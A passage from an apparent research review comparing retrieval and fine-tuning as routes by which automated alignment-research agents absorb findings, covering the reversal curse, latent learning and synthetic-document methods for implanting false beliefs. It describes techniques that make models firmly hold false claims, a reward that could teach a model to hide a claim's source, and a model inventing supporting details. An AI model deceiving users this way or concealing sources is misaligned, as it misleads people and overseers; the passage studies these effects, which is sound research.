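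The third arrangement doesn't require a good query, which fits the evidence that similarity search misses useful papers. But Wen and colleagues give no scores for the comparison and say they did not validate it at full scale. Browsing also becomes harder as a collection grows. The imagined registry of 5,000 failed approaches contains 1.5 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token context. At 15 tokens each, the titles would take up only 75,000 tokens, so an agent could still scan them all and open the promising ones, but it could not do this with millions of papers.

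### How the August agents used the literature

In August, Chen and colleagues gave the literature a more formal role. Their study covered ten alignment failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each one, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to behave better.

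Before a team began, four "librarian" agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed earlier work. Each covered one area: general safety training, methods for the particular failure, causes and measurement, or recent work in neighbouring areas. They wrote an entry for each method, giving its main idea, when it should or shouldn't help, and a recipe detailed enough to reproduce it. The five researchers could add entries during the run. For example, one working on sycophancy added an entry on how to keep a model from losing general abilities during training.

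Each round of work then followed the same steps:

1. The agent read the survey and a leaderboard of results, searched the web, and ranked a few candidate methods.
2. It wrote a short paper describing its chosen method, with at least five references and no results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained on the output of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
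5. The agent posted the result and the code to the team's forum.

The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped improving. Starting each round in a fresh session kept old search results from piling up in the context.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the available improvement, or headroom, that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

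Here $\text{baseline}_b$ is the target model's score on benchmark $b$ before training, and 1 is a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scores zero overall if it leaves any one of them unimproved. A separate check rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the headroom. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

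This design reduces several of the risks in the retrieval chain. Agents consult the literature in every round, so they don't have to decide to search, and the librarians have already done much of the finding and reading. But all five researchers depend on the same survey, so an omission by one librarian can affect the whole team.

### Removing the forum, the survey and the internet

Chen and colleagues also reran the sycophancy search with parts of the system removed to test which of these sources mattered. The table gives the best result among the first 150 scored methods in each condition.

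| What the agents had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, survey and internet | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet and no survey | 20.7% |
| A survey prepared in advance, but no internet | 29.4% |

At face value, the survey added nearly nine percentage points when the agents had no internet, and the forum added about six. But the agents also did better without the internet than with it, as long as they had the survey. Chance is the simpler explanation, though web searches might have distracted them from better ideas. Each result in the table comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the gaps in the table, so the ordering is only suggestive.

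Agents posted code to the forum along with their findings, so a team without the forum lost working programs as well as written records. Some of the six points may reflect the time agents spent rewriting code that another agent had already written.

The study's run with neither internet nor survey came closest to testing trained knowledge alone, although its agents could still read one another's results. It finished only 2.6 points below the full system. If repeated runs confirmed this small gap, it would suggest that training had already given Opus 4.8 most of the information it needed about sycophancy, a failure with a large published literature. The same agents might depend much more on retrieval for a problem whose main findings appeared after their knowledge cutoff.

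## Which route lets a model draw further conclusions from a record?

Models usually draw conclusions more readily from a record in their context than from one they learned in training. In some experiments, a model can recite a fact it learned in training but cannot make even a simple inference from it, though it does so easily when the same fact is in the prompt. Training may still be the better way to acquire a general skill from many records, but there is less evidence for this. Nearly all the experiments use invented facts, and many use small or old models.

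### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact came in 30 wordings, either all with the name first or all with the description first. When a question followed the trained order, accuracy was 96.7% for facts stated description first and 50% for facts stated name first. When the question reversed the order, accuracy fell to 0.1% and zero, respectively, and the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

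Larger models, more data, a question-and-answer format and examples of other facts in both orders did not help. But the models could easily reverse a statement in their context, so they did not lack the logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same view from controlled experiments. It attributes the failure to word order in the training data and reports that training on both orders largely removes it.

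Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", it reads A and has to predict B, so the update changes what the model associates with A. The model doesn't have to predict A from B in that step, so it may never form the association from B to A.

The same pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in the opposite order.

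The recorded sentence "method M failed in model B" would help an agent that is already considering M and needs to check whether it worked in B. But at the start of a project, an agent is more likely to need a list of methods that have failed in B, which reverses the order. A model could therefore have learned about the failure and still not mention it.

An author can reduce this risk by also writing "among the methods that failed in model B is method M". The wording needs care because swapping the two ends of a true sentence can make it false, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, M's failure in B does not imply that every failure in B involved M.

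Developers can also train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, as Golovneva and colleagues do. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a special kind of training data that raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50%.

Such fixes may not teach a model to reverse facts in general. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods in which a model fills in masked words. These methods improved reversals only when they made the model predict the missing name, and the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, a developer has to train the model on each direction separately, and perhaps on each further conclusion too.

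### The same facts by both routes

Lampinen and colleagues compared the routes directly by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in context or through fine-tuning, then testing it on conclusions those facts implied. For the in-context condition, they put the whole training set into the prompt, except with the largest datasets, where they used only an eighth of it because the model did worse as the prompt grew. They scored the model by the probability it gave to each possible answer, so it did not write out any reasoning first.

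On the celebrity facts from the 2023 study, the model was nearly perfect on reversals when the facts were in its context, but after plain fine-tuning it scored near zero, which is worse than guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the question.

Another test used a hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to decide whether glon were more or less dangerous than femp. It still did better with the comparisons in context than after fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. The nonsense words may partly explain the smaller margin, since accuracy in context also fell when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Research records mostly use familiar words, so this test may understate the advantage of context for them.

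A third test used syllogisms. The model saw pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and had to infer how troff and yomp were related. After fine-tuning on the statements, it did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because word association is enough for some forms of syllogism. It did much better when the statements were in its context.

The largest test described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The categories had a realistic hierarchy, but nonsense words replaced the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. Models did moderately better on reversals and syllogisms with the articles in context than after fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals in this test, probably because models could also infer the answer from related facts. For example, if a model has learned that birds include eagles, learning that eagles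 have wings may help it classify an eagle as a bird. The literature contains few such related facts about a single failed experiment.

The hardest questions in this test were about categories for which the training data stated only the parent category. The model had to infer everything else, and context barely helped. Context also lost its advantage on some tests, including syllogisms, with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. How much a model benefits from having a record in context therefore depends on how well it reasons about what it reads.

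To improve training, Lampinen and colleagues then had a model write out conclusions from the training data in its context, and added these to the fine-tuning set. They used one prompt to get rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence. In another, they gave the model the whole training set and asked what followed from one document in light of the rest.

Fine-tuning on the expanded set did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals, and better on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many questions about the 110 categories. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers split the expanded documents into single sentences, possibly because a model learns little from a sentence that the previous ones have made predictable.

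A model can therefore learn conclusions through training if another model or a person draws them first. For a registry of failed approaches, that model or person could write entries connecting one failure with another before a developer trains on them.

### Combining two records

A model needs two records to work out that M will probably fail in model C, the lightly modified copy of B. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this kind of inference in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with the two facts always in separate documents. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

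The models did well when they could reason step by step. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance, although they could recall each fact separately. The training data included worked examples for 450 other chains of facts, so the models had seen the kind of answer required. The researchers also tried forcing the first fact into earlier layers of the network than the second, and training the model to represent the linking person internally, but neither helped.

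The models could answer immediately if the two facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises work on why models fail to combine facts they know. In that work, models often identified the item linking the two facts internally but did not use it in their later layers.

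Automated alignment researchers can reason in writing, so they don't have to make such inferences in one step. An agent that has learned both records could write that C is a copy of B, recall that M failed in B, and conclude that M will probably fail in C. But it has to think of C's origin first. If it asks which methods to avoid in C, it also runs into the reversal problem, because it must start from B and recall which methods failed there. It could work around this by listing candidate methods and checking each one, if M is on its list.

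The agent can combine the two records directly if both are in its context, but a search for M may miss a note about C that doesn't mention M. Combining the routes might therefore work well. If C's origin is common knowledge, the agent may have learned it in pretraining and would need to retrieve only the report of M's failure. The Python result makes this plausible, though the models in that experiment had learned both facts in training.

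### Latent learning

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat the reversal failure as one case of a wider problem. Latent learning means acquiring information that is irrelevant to the present task but may be useful for a later one. Psychologists introduced the term to describe rats exploring mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but hurried to the right place when they later needed them. Lampinen and colleagues claim that AI models mostly fail to learn this way through their weights.

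Let $x$ be a document, $t$ a question about it, and $f(x,t)$ the answer. A model trained on the sequence $[x, t, f(x,t)]$ can usually answer $t$ later without the document. Suppose the model has also learned, from other documents, to answer another kind of question, $t'$. It can give the right answer, $f(x,t')$, with $x$ in its context, but usually not without it. For example, if $x$ is "Plato taught Aristotle", the model can say from memory whom Plato taught, but it needs the sentence in its context to say who taught Aristotle.

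This happens because each training update makes the text in the training data more probable, and that text does not contain the answer to $t'$. The answer still follows from the document, so an agent that retrieves the document can use it to answer questions that nobody considered during training.

In an experiment with 4,096 codebooks, each codebook matched 40 input symbols to output symbols. For some codebooks, the training data defined every match but included no encoding exercises that used certain ones. The model could recite the definitions of those matches and could use them when the definitions were in its context, but it almost always failed to use them from memory.

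The researchers then put the relevant document into the model's context, usually along with some irrelevant ones. The model did very well on both the codebooks and a set of reversals. Retrieving only irrelevant documents helped little. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, agents had to find objects that they had often passed but never had as a goal. Retrieval helped them succeed more often, but they still failed often.

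The researchers always supplied a relevant document, so these results show what retrieval can do when the search never fails. By comparison, Li and Zhao's search agent answered only about a quarter of its questions correctly. The models also needed practice in using their context. Without training documents that stated a fact together with its reversal, accuracy on reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document supplied. The corresponding figure for codebooks was about 6%. Large language models get a great deal of this practice from ordinary text, so a lack of it should be less of a problem for current research agents.

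Models do sometimes combine facts from their training data without using retrieval. In one experiment that *Latent learning* discusses, a model learned from separate documents that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model answered in German. The paper suggests that word association may explain this, and notes that success rates in such studies are usually low.

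*Latent learning* also points out that adding conclusions to the training data requires someone to guess in advance which ones will matter. This would be hard for research records. When the developer trains on the post about M, model C may not exist yet, so nobody could write out what M's failure implies for C. An agent that retrieves the post after C's release can draw that conclusion.

### The case for learning in weights

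In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that an agent which only keeps and retrieves notes has not learned from its experience. They compare its notes to a diary, which helps only when its owner consults it. The agent starts each session with the same weights however many notes it has collected, so its ability without the notes never changes. They also cite research in which physics novices grouped problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principles, such as conservation of energy. They recommend keeping retrieval and adding a way to train selected experience into the weights.

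Their theorem concerns an agent that must predict the result of combining any two of $k$ concepts. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the agent has stored the results for $n$ of them. The theorem assumes that a system using retrieval is always right about stored pairs, and is right about new pairs at most a share $\bar{\alpha}$ of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\alpha}$$

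To reach a target accuracy of $1-\delta$, it must store at least

$$n_R \geq \frac{1-\delta-\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}}\,N$$

results. Since $N$ grows with the square of $k$, so does this number. A suitable learner that updates its weights needs only

$$n_P = O\left(\frac{d\log(1/\delta) + \log(1/\beta)}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, up to a constant factor. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the family of rules from which the learner chooses, and $1-\beta$ is the probability that it reaches the target. The learner's needs depend on the complexity of the rule instead of the number of pairs.

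Suppose an agent must predict which pairs of 100 training methods work well together, and the target is to get 90% of the 4,950 pairs right. If the model predicts half of the new pairs correctly, the agent needs at least 3,960 stored results. If the model predicts 80% correctly, the agent needs at least 2,475. If the model predicts 90% correctly, it already meets the target, and the theorem sets no minimum.

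The argument therefore depends heavily on $\bar{\alpha}$. Xu and colleagues say researchers can measure it for each task. They accept that more examples, better prompts or a rule written in the context could raise it, and they expect it to be low in specialised areas that pretraining barely covered, such as new clinical protocols. It may be higher in a field with many published papers, like alignment research, at least for older problems.

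The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the right rule. It does not show that fine-tuning a language model will find it, and the reversal experiments give some reason to doubt that it will. A simple rule may also not exist. If the success of combining two methods depends mostly on unrelated details, $d$ may be about as large as the number of pairs, in which case training loses its advantage.

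Xu and colleagues' most direct evidence is *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which they describe as showing that experience stored in weights outperforms external storage, and that the gap grows on new types of question. The study supports this only weakly. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to generate advice about a task, such as likely programming mistakes, and gave this advice to an agent that also kept notes on its failed attempts. They compared this agent with an agent that retrieved solutions to similar past problems. The accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

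| Benchmark | No memory | Notes and retrieved solutions | Notes and trained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.6% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 48.2% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 57.7% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (multi-step questions) | 40.3% | 80.3% | 88.7% |

Training scored higher than retrieval on every benchmark except mathematics, where using both gave the best result, 75.5%. For mathematics and question answering, the advice model had trained on problems from the same benchmarks, so these scores are weak evidence about new kinds of question. The programming results are a better test of transfer, because the training for programming used other problems.

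However, the training data came from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, so the two agents did not start with the same information. When Llama generated the data itself, the agent with trained advice scored 78.1% on HumanEval, slightly below the retrieval agent, but it still scored higher on HotpotQA, with 76.3%.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other comparisons have mixed results, and that they have not run an experiment on a frontier model with equal computing budgets. They propose one in which agents encounter concepts separately over many sessions and then have to combine them. It would compare retrieved cases, retrieved summaries of rules, training and a hybrid, and would settle much more than the theorem does.

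### A skill from hundreds of records

The record about M might be one of 500 reports on which methods fail in which models. An agent that learned the pattern behind them could predict that a method would fail before spending computing time on it. At 300 tokens each, the reports would total 150,000 tokens, which fits easily into a one-million-token context.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive a limit on what training could add in this situation. They measure the benefit of data by the number of bits it saves a model in predicting the answers to new questions. For both context and weights, the expected benefit is

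$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \parallel p_0) - \text{decoding loss}$$

The first term is the information about the answer $Q$ in the memory $Z$, which is either the processed context or the updated weights. The second is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations about answers, which even an uninformative context can provide. The decoding loss is the benefit lost because the model uses its memory imperfectly.

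If all the records fit in the context, the context contains all their information, and the weights cannot hold more. Training on the same records can then add only the conclusions that the records support but the model fails to draw while reading them.

That loss could be large for a general skill. Finding a pattern across 500 failures is harder than finding one fact, and most models get worse at using their context as it grows. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught a model an invented mathematical procedure that turned $b^x$ into $x^b$ and "sin" into "meep", among other rules, and tested it on new combinations of the rules. With few examples, putting them in context generally worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples steadily improved fine-tuning but hardly changed performance in context.

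Chlon and Huang report a similar shift in predicting air pressure on aircraft wing sections. With 32 designs, a model that read the designs in context beat a trained model in two of three runs. With 128, the trained model won every run. But the number of examples doesn't alone determine which approach does better. On two tables of data, a model reading 128 rows in context consistently beat a standard method trained on the same rows. These are numerical prediction tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how an agent would learn research judgement.

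If there are only a few records about M, it therefore makes sense to put them in the context. Training becomes more attractive when there are hundreds of records that share a pattern, especially if the developer adds worked-out inferences. An agent could also read the records once and write down the pattern, such as "methods that train a model on its own answers fail when good answers are rare". Other agents could then retrieve this rule and check it against the original reports.

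## Which route makes a model hold a finding as true?

An agent can draw correct conclusions from a record without believing it, as a reader can work out what must follow in a novel. Retrieval makes such conclusions easier to draw, but training is much better at making a model hold a claim as its own knowledge. In the experiments so far, a model that reads a false claim in its prompt often answers as if it were true, but usually says where the claim came from and tends to drop it when challenged. A model trained on thousands of documents that assume the claim will state it as fact and defend it, unless the claim is absurd.

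Nearly all of this evidence concerns false claims. To see whether a belief has changed, researchers need a claim that the model would otherwise reject, and models rarely reject true findings.

### Measuring how deeply a model believes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They measure it in three ways, which are easiest to explain with one of their false facts, that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

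The first measure is generality, meaning whether the model uses the fact in relevant tasks without being asked about it. The researchers had models write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.

Robustness is whether the model sticks to the fact under scrutiny. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, it had to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, or defend the fact over four turns against another model that pointed out contradictions.

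The last measure uses a truth probe to test how the model represents a claim internally. The probe is a simple classifier trained to tell ordinary true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the probe then classifies the false claim "cakes bake at 450°F" as true, the model represents that claim much as it represents real knowledge.

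Generality alone is weak evidence of belief, because a model can use a claim just to be cooperative. For this reason, the essay *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that it counts against a test if a false sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) scores well on it. The robustness measures are more informative, because a model that is merely cooperating has little reason to keep asserting the claim when challenged.

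### Prompting, editing and training compared

Slocum and colleagues used three methods to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Prompting was the method closest to retrieval. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.

The second method, AlphaEdit, changes the model's weights directly. It finds a layer involved in recalling a fact and alters that layer so the model's representation of a subject, such as the right temperature for cakes, leads to a new answer. The method was a poor fit for the detailed stories, which the researchers had to break into one-sentence edits.

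The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers gave a language model a description of a world in which the fact was true. The model listed kinds of document that might exist there, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Including the web pages made Llama less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

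Prompting and document training both passed the tests of generality, except on the most absurd facts. Models trained on a different law of gravity also adjusted their estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact and leaving the rest unchanged.

Only the document-trained models kept asserting the false facts when challenged. One such fact was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had actually rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model immediately gave the true result, while the trained model insisted that the amendment had passed and repeated the invented vote share. Extra reasoning didn't help either. In a version of the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which is built to reason before answering, the model changed its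 position in at most 10% of reasoning traces, even when the instructions urged it to look for contradictions.

Ordinary truth probes classified most facts as true after either prompting or document training, so Slocum and colleagues built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate the false ones from true statements. They then tested each probe on a fact it had not been trained on. The table gives the results for document training.

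| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Harder probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Missed all |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected all |
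| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected all |

The probe's ability to detect facts taught through synthetic documents does not prove that the model disbelieves them. The probe may have relied on quirks of the documents, which described their facts as surprising much more often than ordinary web text does. The results for events after the cutoff are also less impressive than they look, because the original model already found many of those invented events plausible.

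The prompted model is also an imperfect stand-in for an agent reading a paper. When Slocum and colleagues varied how they presented evidence, a system prompt swayed models least and a web search result swayed them most. Their main comparison therefore probably understates how far a retrieved document can sway a model, at least until someone challenges it.

### Claims that resist implantation

A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The best predictor of such failures was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before this training. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's rating of a fact's plausibility predicted much less.

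Belief in an implanted fact usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though belief in egregious facts kept strengthening with more. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

"Method M failed in model B" is an unremarkable claim, so a model would probably accept it about as readily as a minor news event. A report that a standard safety method never works would contradict thousands of other documents, and training might produce only the kind of shallow belief seen with gravity. Of the 24 facts, the closest to an AI research result was an invented "Universal Convergence Theorem" that all neural networks above a modest size reach equivalent solutions. Slocum and colleagues classed it as a subtle falsehood.

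Using both routes did not reliably deepen belief. When the researchers also gave trained models a persuasive system prompt, belief rose marginally for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, but fell significantly for egregious falsehoods.

### One fact by both routes

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, make the comparison more directly. They put a false fact in a labelled tag in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, and they also trained 25 copies of the model, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without ever naming the prompt as its source, in its answer or its reasoning.

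By that standard, the original model almost never held what it read in the tag as true. In one set of tests, 30% of its responses accepted the fact, but only 8% did so without mentioning the source. The trained copies stated their facts as their own knowledge. After a user told the original model twice that reliable sources contradicted the tagged fact, it maintained the fact in only 0.6% of conversations.

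Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make it more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words had meanings such as "false" or "mistaken" just after the model read the tag. The average was 0.53 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. In the copies trained on a fact, the average for that fact was 0.006. The original model apparently represented the claim as false even though it sometimes answered as if the claim were true.

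This seems to conflict with the ordinary truth probes, which classified prompted facts as true. The two experiments used different models and instruments, and one used persuasive prompts while the other used a bare sentence. A detailed, convincing text may change a model's internal response more than a single line. Behaviourally, however, models in both studies easily abandoned prompted claims.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

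Sutradhar and Roger then tried to combine the routes. Their method, prompt-conditioned synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a single model on documents about many false facts. Each document follows a tag containing its fact, and the model learns to predict the document but not the tag. This teaches the model to treat whatever is in the tag as established. The main version used 1,025 facts and about half a million documents. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary requests with an empty or irrelevant tag so that the model would not bring up facts where they did not belong.

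The test used facts absent from training. On simple questions, belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, with each tenfold increase in facts adding a similar amount. Some of those answers may still have cited the prompt, since a stricter count in the same study gives about 0.54 for 100 facts and 0.76 for 4,000. Belief also rose for false claims from two public datasets, but only to about 0.6.

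On questions about a fact's implications, the combined method did nearly as well as training on that fact alone, but it was weaker under push-back. After two rebuttals, the model still held the tagged fact in 47% of conversations, far more often than the original model but less often than the copies trained on individual facts. A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised this to 55%. But as Sutradhar and Roger point out, such a reward could teach a model to hide its source without making it believe the claim more firmly.

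Two further results suggest the habit may not transfer well to research agents. When the tag held a news article or policy document instead of one sentence, the model cited it more, and before reinforcement learning its rate of belief without citation fell from 0.77 to about 0.4. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of tagged facts after training but did so without citing them at most 20% of the time. More capable models may keep better track of where a claim came from, although one model is weak evidence for this.

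### Findings newer than the model

Facts dated after the knowledge cutoff were an exception in every test of the combined method. The model kept attributing them to the prompt, and it believed them much less than a model trained on the individual fact did. They should have been the easiest to accept, because the model knew nothing that contradicted them.

Sutradhar and Roger explain this by the absence of prior knowledge. If the tag gives a false launch date for the Hubble telescope, the model can fit the date into its extensive knowledge of Hubble. If the tag reports a discovery from a month its training data doesn't cover, the claim could only have come from the prompt. Slocum and colleagues saw a related effect. Their original model declined to answer about half the questions on events after its cutoff because they were too recent, but only about a fifth after training on documents about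 the events.

The newest results are often the most useful to automated researchers, but a model trained before they were published can get them only through retrieval. The agents in the August study by Chen and colleagues could read about the April study and cite it, but they would probably have treated its findings as something a document reported. A model will hold such a finding the way it holds older ones only if a developer trains it on the finding after publication, and by then agents may have been using the document for months.

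It is unclear whether the date or the unfamiliarity matters more. A failed experiment from 2023 that stayed in a private log is as new to the model as one from last week, but only the recent one has a date that shows the model couldn't have known about it. Testing the same invented result with an old date and a recent one would help separate the two explanations.

### Citing a finding and simply knowing it

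Sutradhar and Roger count a citation as a failure because they want to test how models behave when they hold a false belief. In research, a citation is usually an advantage, because an agent that writes "according to this log, M failed in B" tells its colleagues where to check the claim.

A model that holds the finding as its own knowledge offers no such trail and may invent one. In one test of the combined method, a model whose tag said that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995 had to account for Apple's own history, in which the company was founded in California in 1976. The model made up a street address for the first office and a later rebranding that had supposedly confused people. An automated researcher defending M's failure this way might make up a convincing sample size for an experiment nobody ran.

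The main advantage of holding a finding in the weights is that it can influence an agent that doesn't search for it. But it does so less reliably than the tests of generality suggest. Højmark and Scheurer, who used the method at the safety organisation Apollo Research, report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but ignored it during a task. In their hypothetical example, a model trained on documents that say European regulators prefer defensive programming might not apply this when asked to rewrite a program in TypeScript. In some of their experiments, recall improved greatly when the documents were closer in content to the task, which here would mean documents about the rules for rewriting TypeScript programs. A developer who wants agents to remember M's failure while planning experiments may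 therefore need documents about planning experiments, as well as documents about M.

Firmness is valuable only if the finding is right. A model that has learned in training that M failed in B will resist a user who wrongly insists that it worked, but it will resist a correct user just as strongly if the original report was mistaken. An author can't rely on a warning in the text to prevent this, since Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models came to treat claims as true even when the training documents flagged them as false. Models abandon a retrieved report more easily, whether or not it is right. Retrieval is therefore safer for results that nobody has replicated, while training suits well-established findings that many agents will need unexpectedly.

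### From false facts to true ones

Training works the same way on true and false text, so the basic contrast between the routes should carry over to true findings, though the effects may differ in strength. A true finding usually fits what a model has already learned, and prior plausibility made implantation easier. True claims in a prompt should also be more stable than these experiments imply, because the prompted models often abandoned a claim when they already knew the right answer, and a model may have no competing answer for a new and true result about M. Falsity words were nearly absent when the original model read true facts, which is consistent with this, although the model probably knew many of those facts already.

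It is harder to predict whether a model will believe a surprising truth. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, the paper by Mayne and colleagues, one commenter points out that models firmly believe many real events that would have seemed implausible beforehand. Pretraining may instill these beliefs because a real event shows up in many independent documents, including ones about its consequences. A surprising experimental result has no such support until other researchers build on it. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts, but they used them to train and check the probes and did not report how firmly the model held them.

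Some of the side effects may occur because the documents are false. Training Qwen3-8B on documents about a single false fact raised its average estimate of the probability that an invented mineral, river or company was real from under 1% to 34%. The combined method raised it to only 12%. Documents about real methods and experiments might cause less of this damage, but Sutradhar and Roger did not test that.

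The amount of text needed is a more practical obstacle. Implanting one belief takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents of 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the imagined registry of 5,000 failed approaches, that comes to 5 to 25 billion tokens, or 5% to 25% of a midtraining mix the size of Olmo 3's. The 142-fold rewriting considered earlier, which was meant only to get questions answered correctly, needed 213 million. True entries that contradict nothing might need far fewer documents, and one document could cover several entries. For the more plausible facts, Slocum and colleagues could also train repeatedly on a smaller set of documents without weakening the belief, which means writing fewer documents but doesn't reduce the amount of training.

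## Which source prevails when a document contradicts what the model learned?

Two experiments on knowledge conflicts had very different results. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) showed models fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, models followed the passages about 96% of the time.

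*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to the coherence of the evidence. If someone swaps the director's name in an article about a film, the rest of the article may still describe the real director, which could make a model less likely to accept the new name. A passage written around the wrong name doesn't contain this inconsistency. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also attributes the gap to the crude substitutions. Jeripity Venkata did not test this explanation directly, and the two experiments were three years apart and used different models.

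Newer models still sometimes keep the original answer when a passage contains a swapped name. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) replaced answers in passages automatically and found that GPT-4o-mini kept the original answer in 47.1% of cases, compared with 34.9% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The match with the 2021 figure is probably a coincidence. The test counted an answer as kept if the model gave it an average probability above 5% per token, so the model may have preferred the swapped name in some of these cases.

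### Answering before reading

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, also ran a new experiment on five commercial and open models, using 450 trivia questions, many about who directed or wrote something. In one condition, the prompt gave a sentence asserting a wrong answer and then the question. In another, the conversation included the model's own answer as its previous turn, followed by a message that said a new source disagreed and gave the same false sentence. A third condition, run on 100 of the questions, told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

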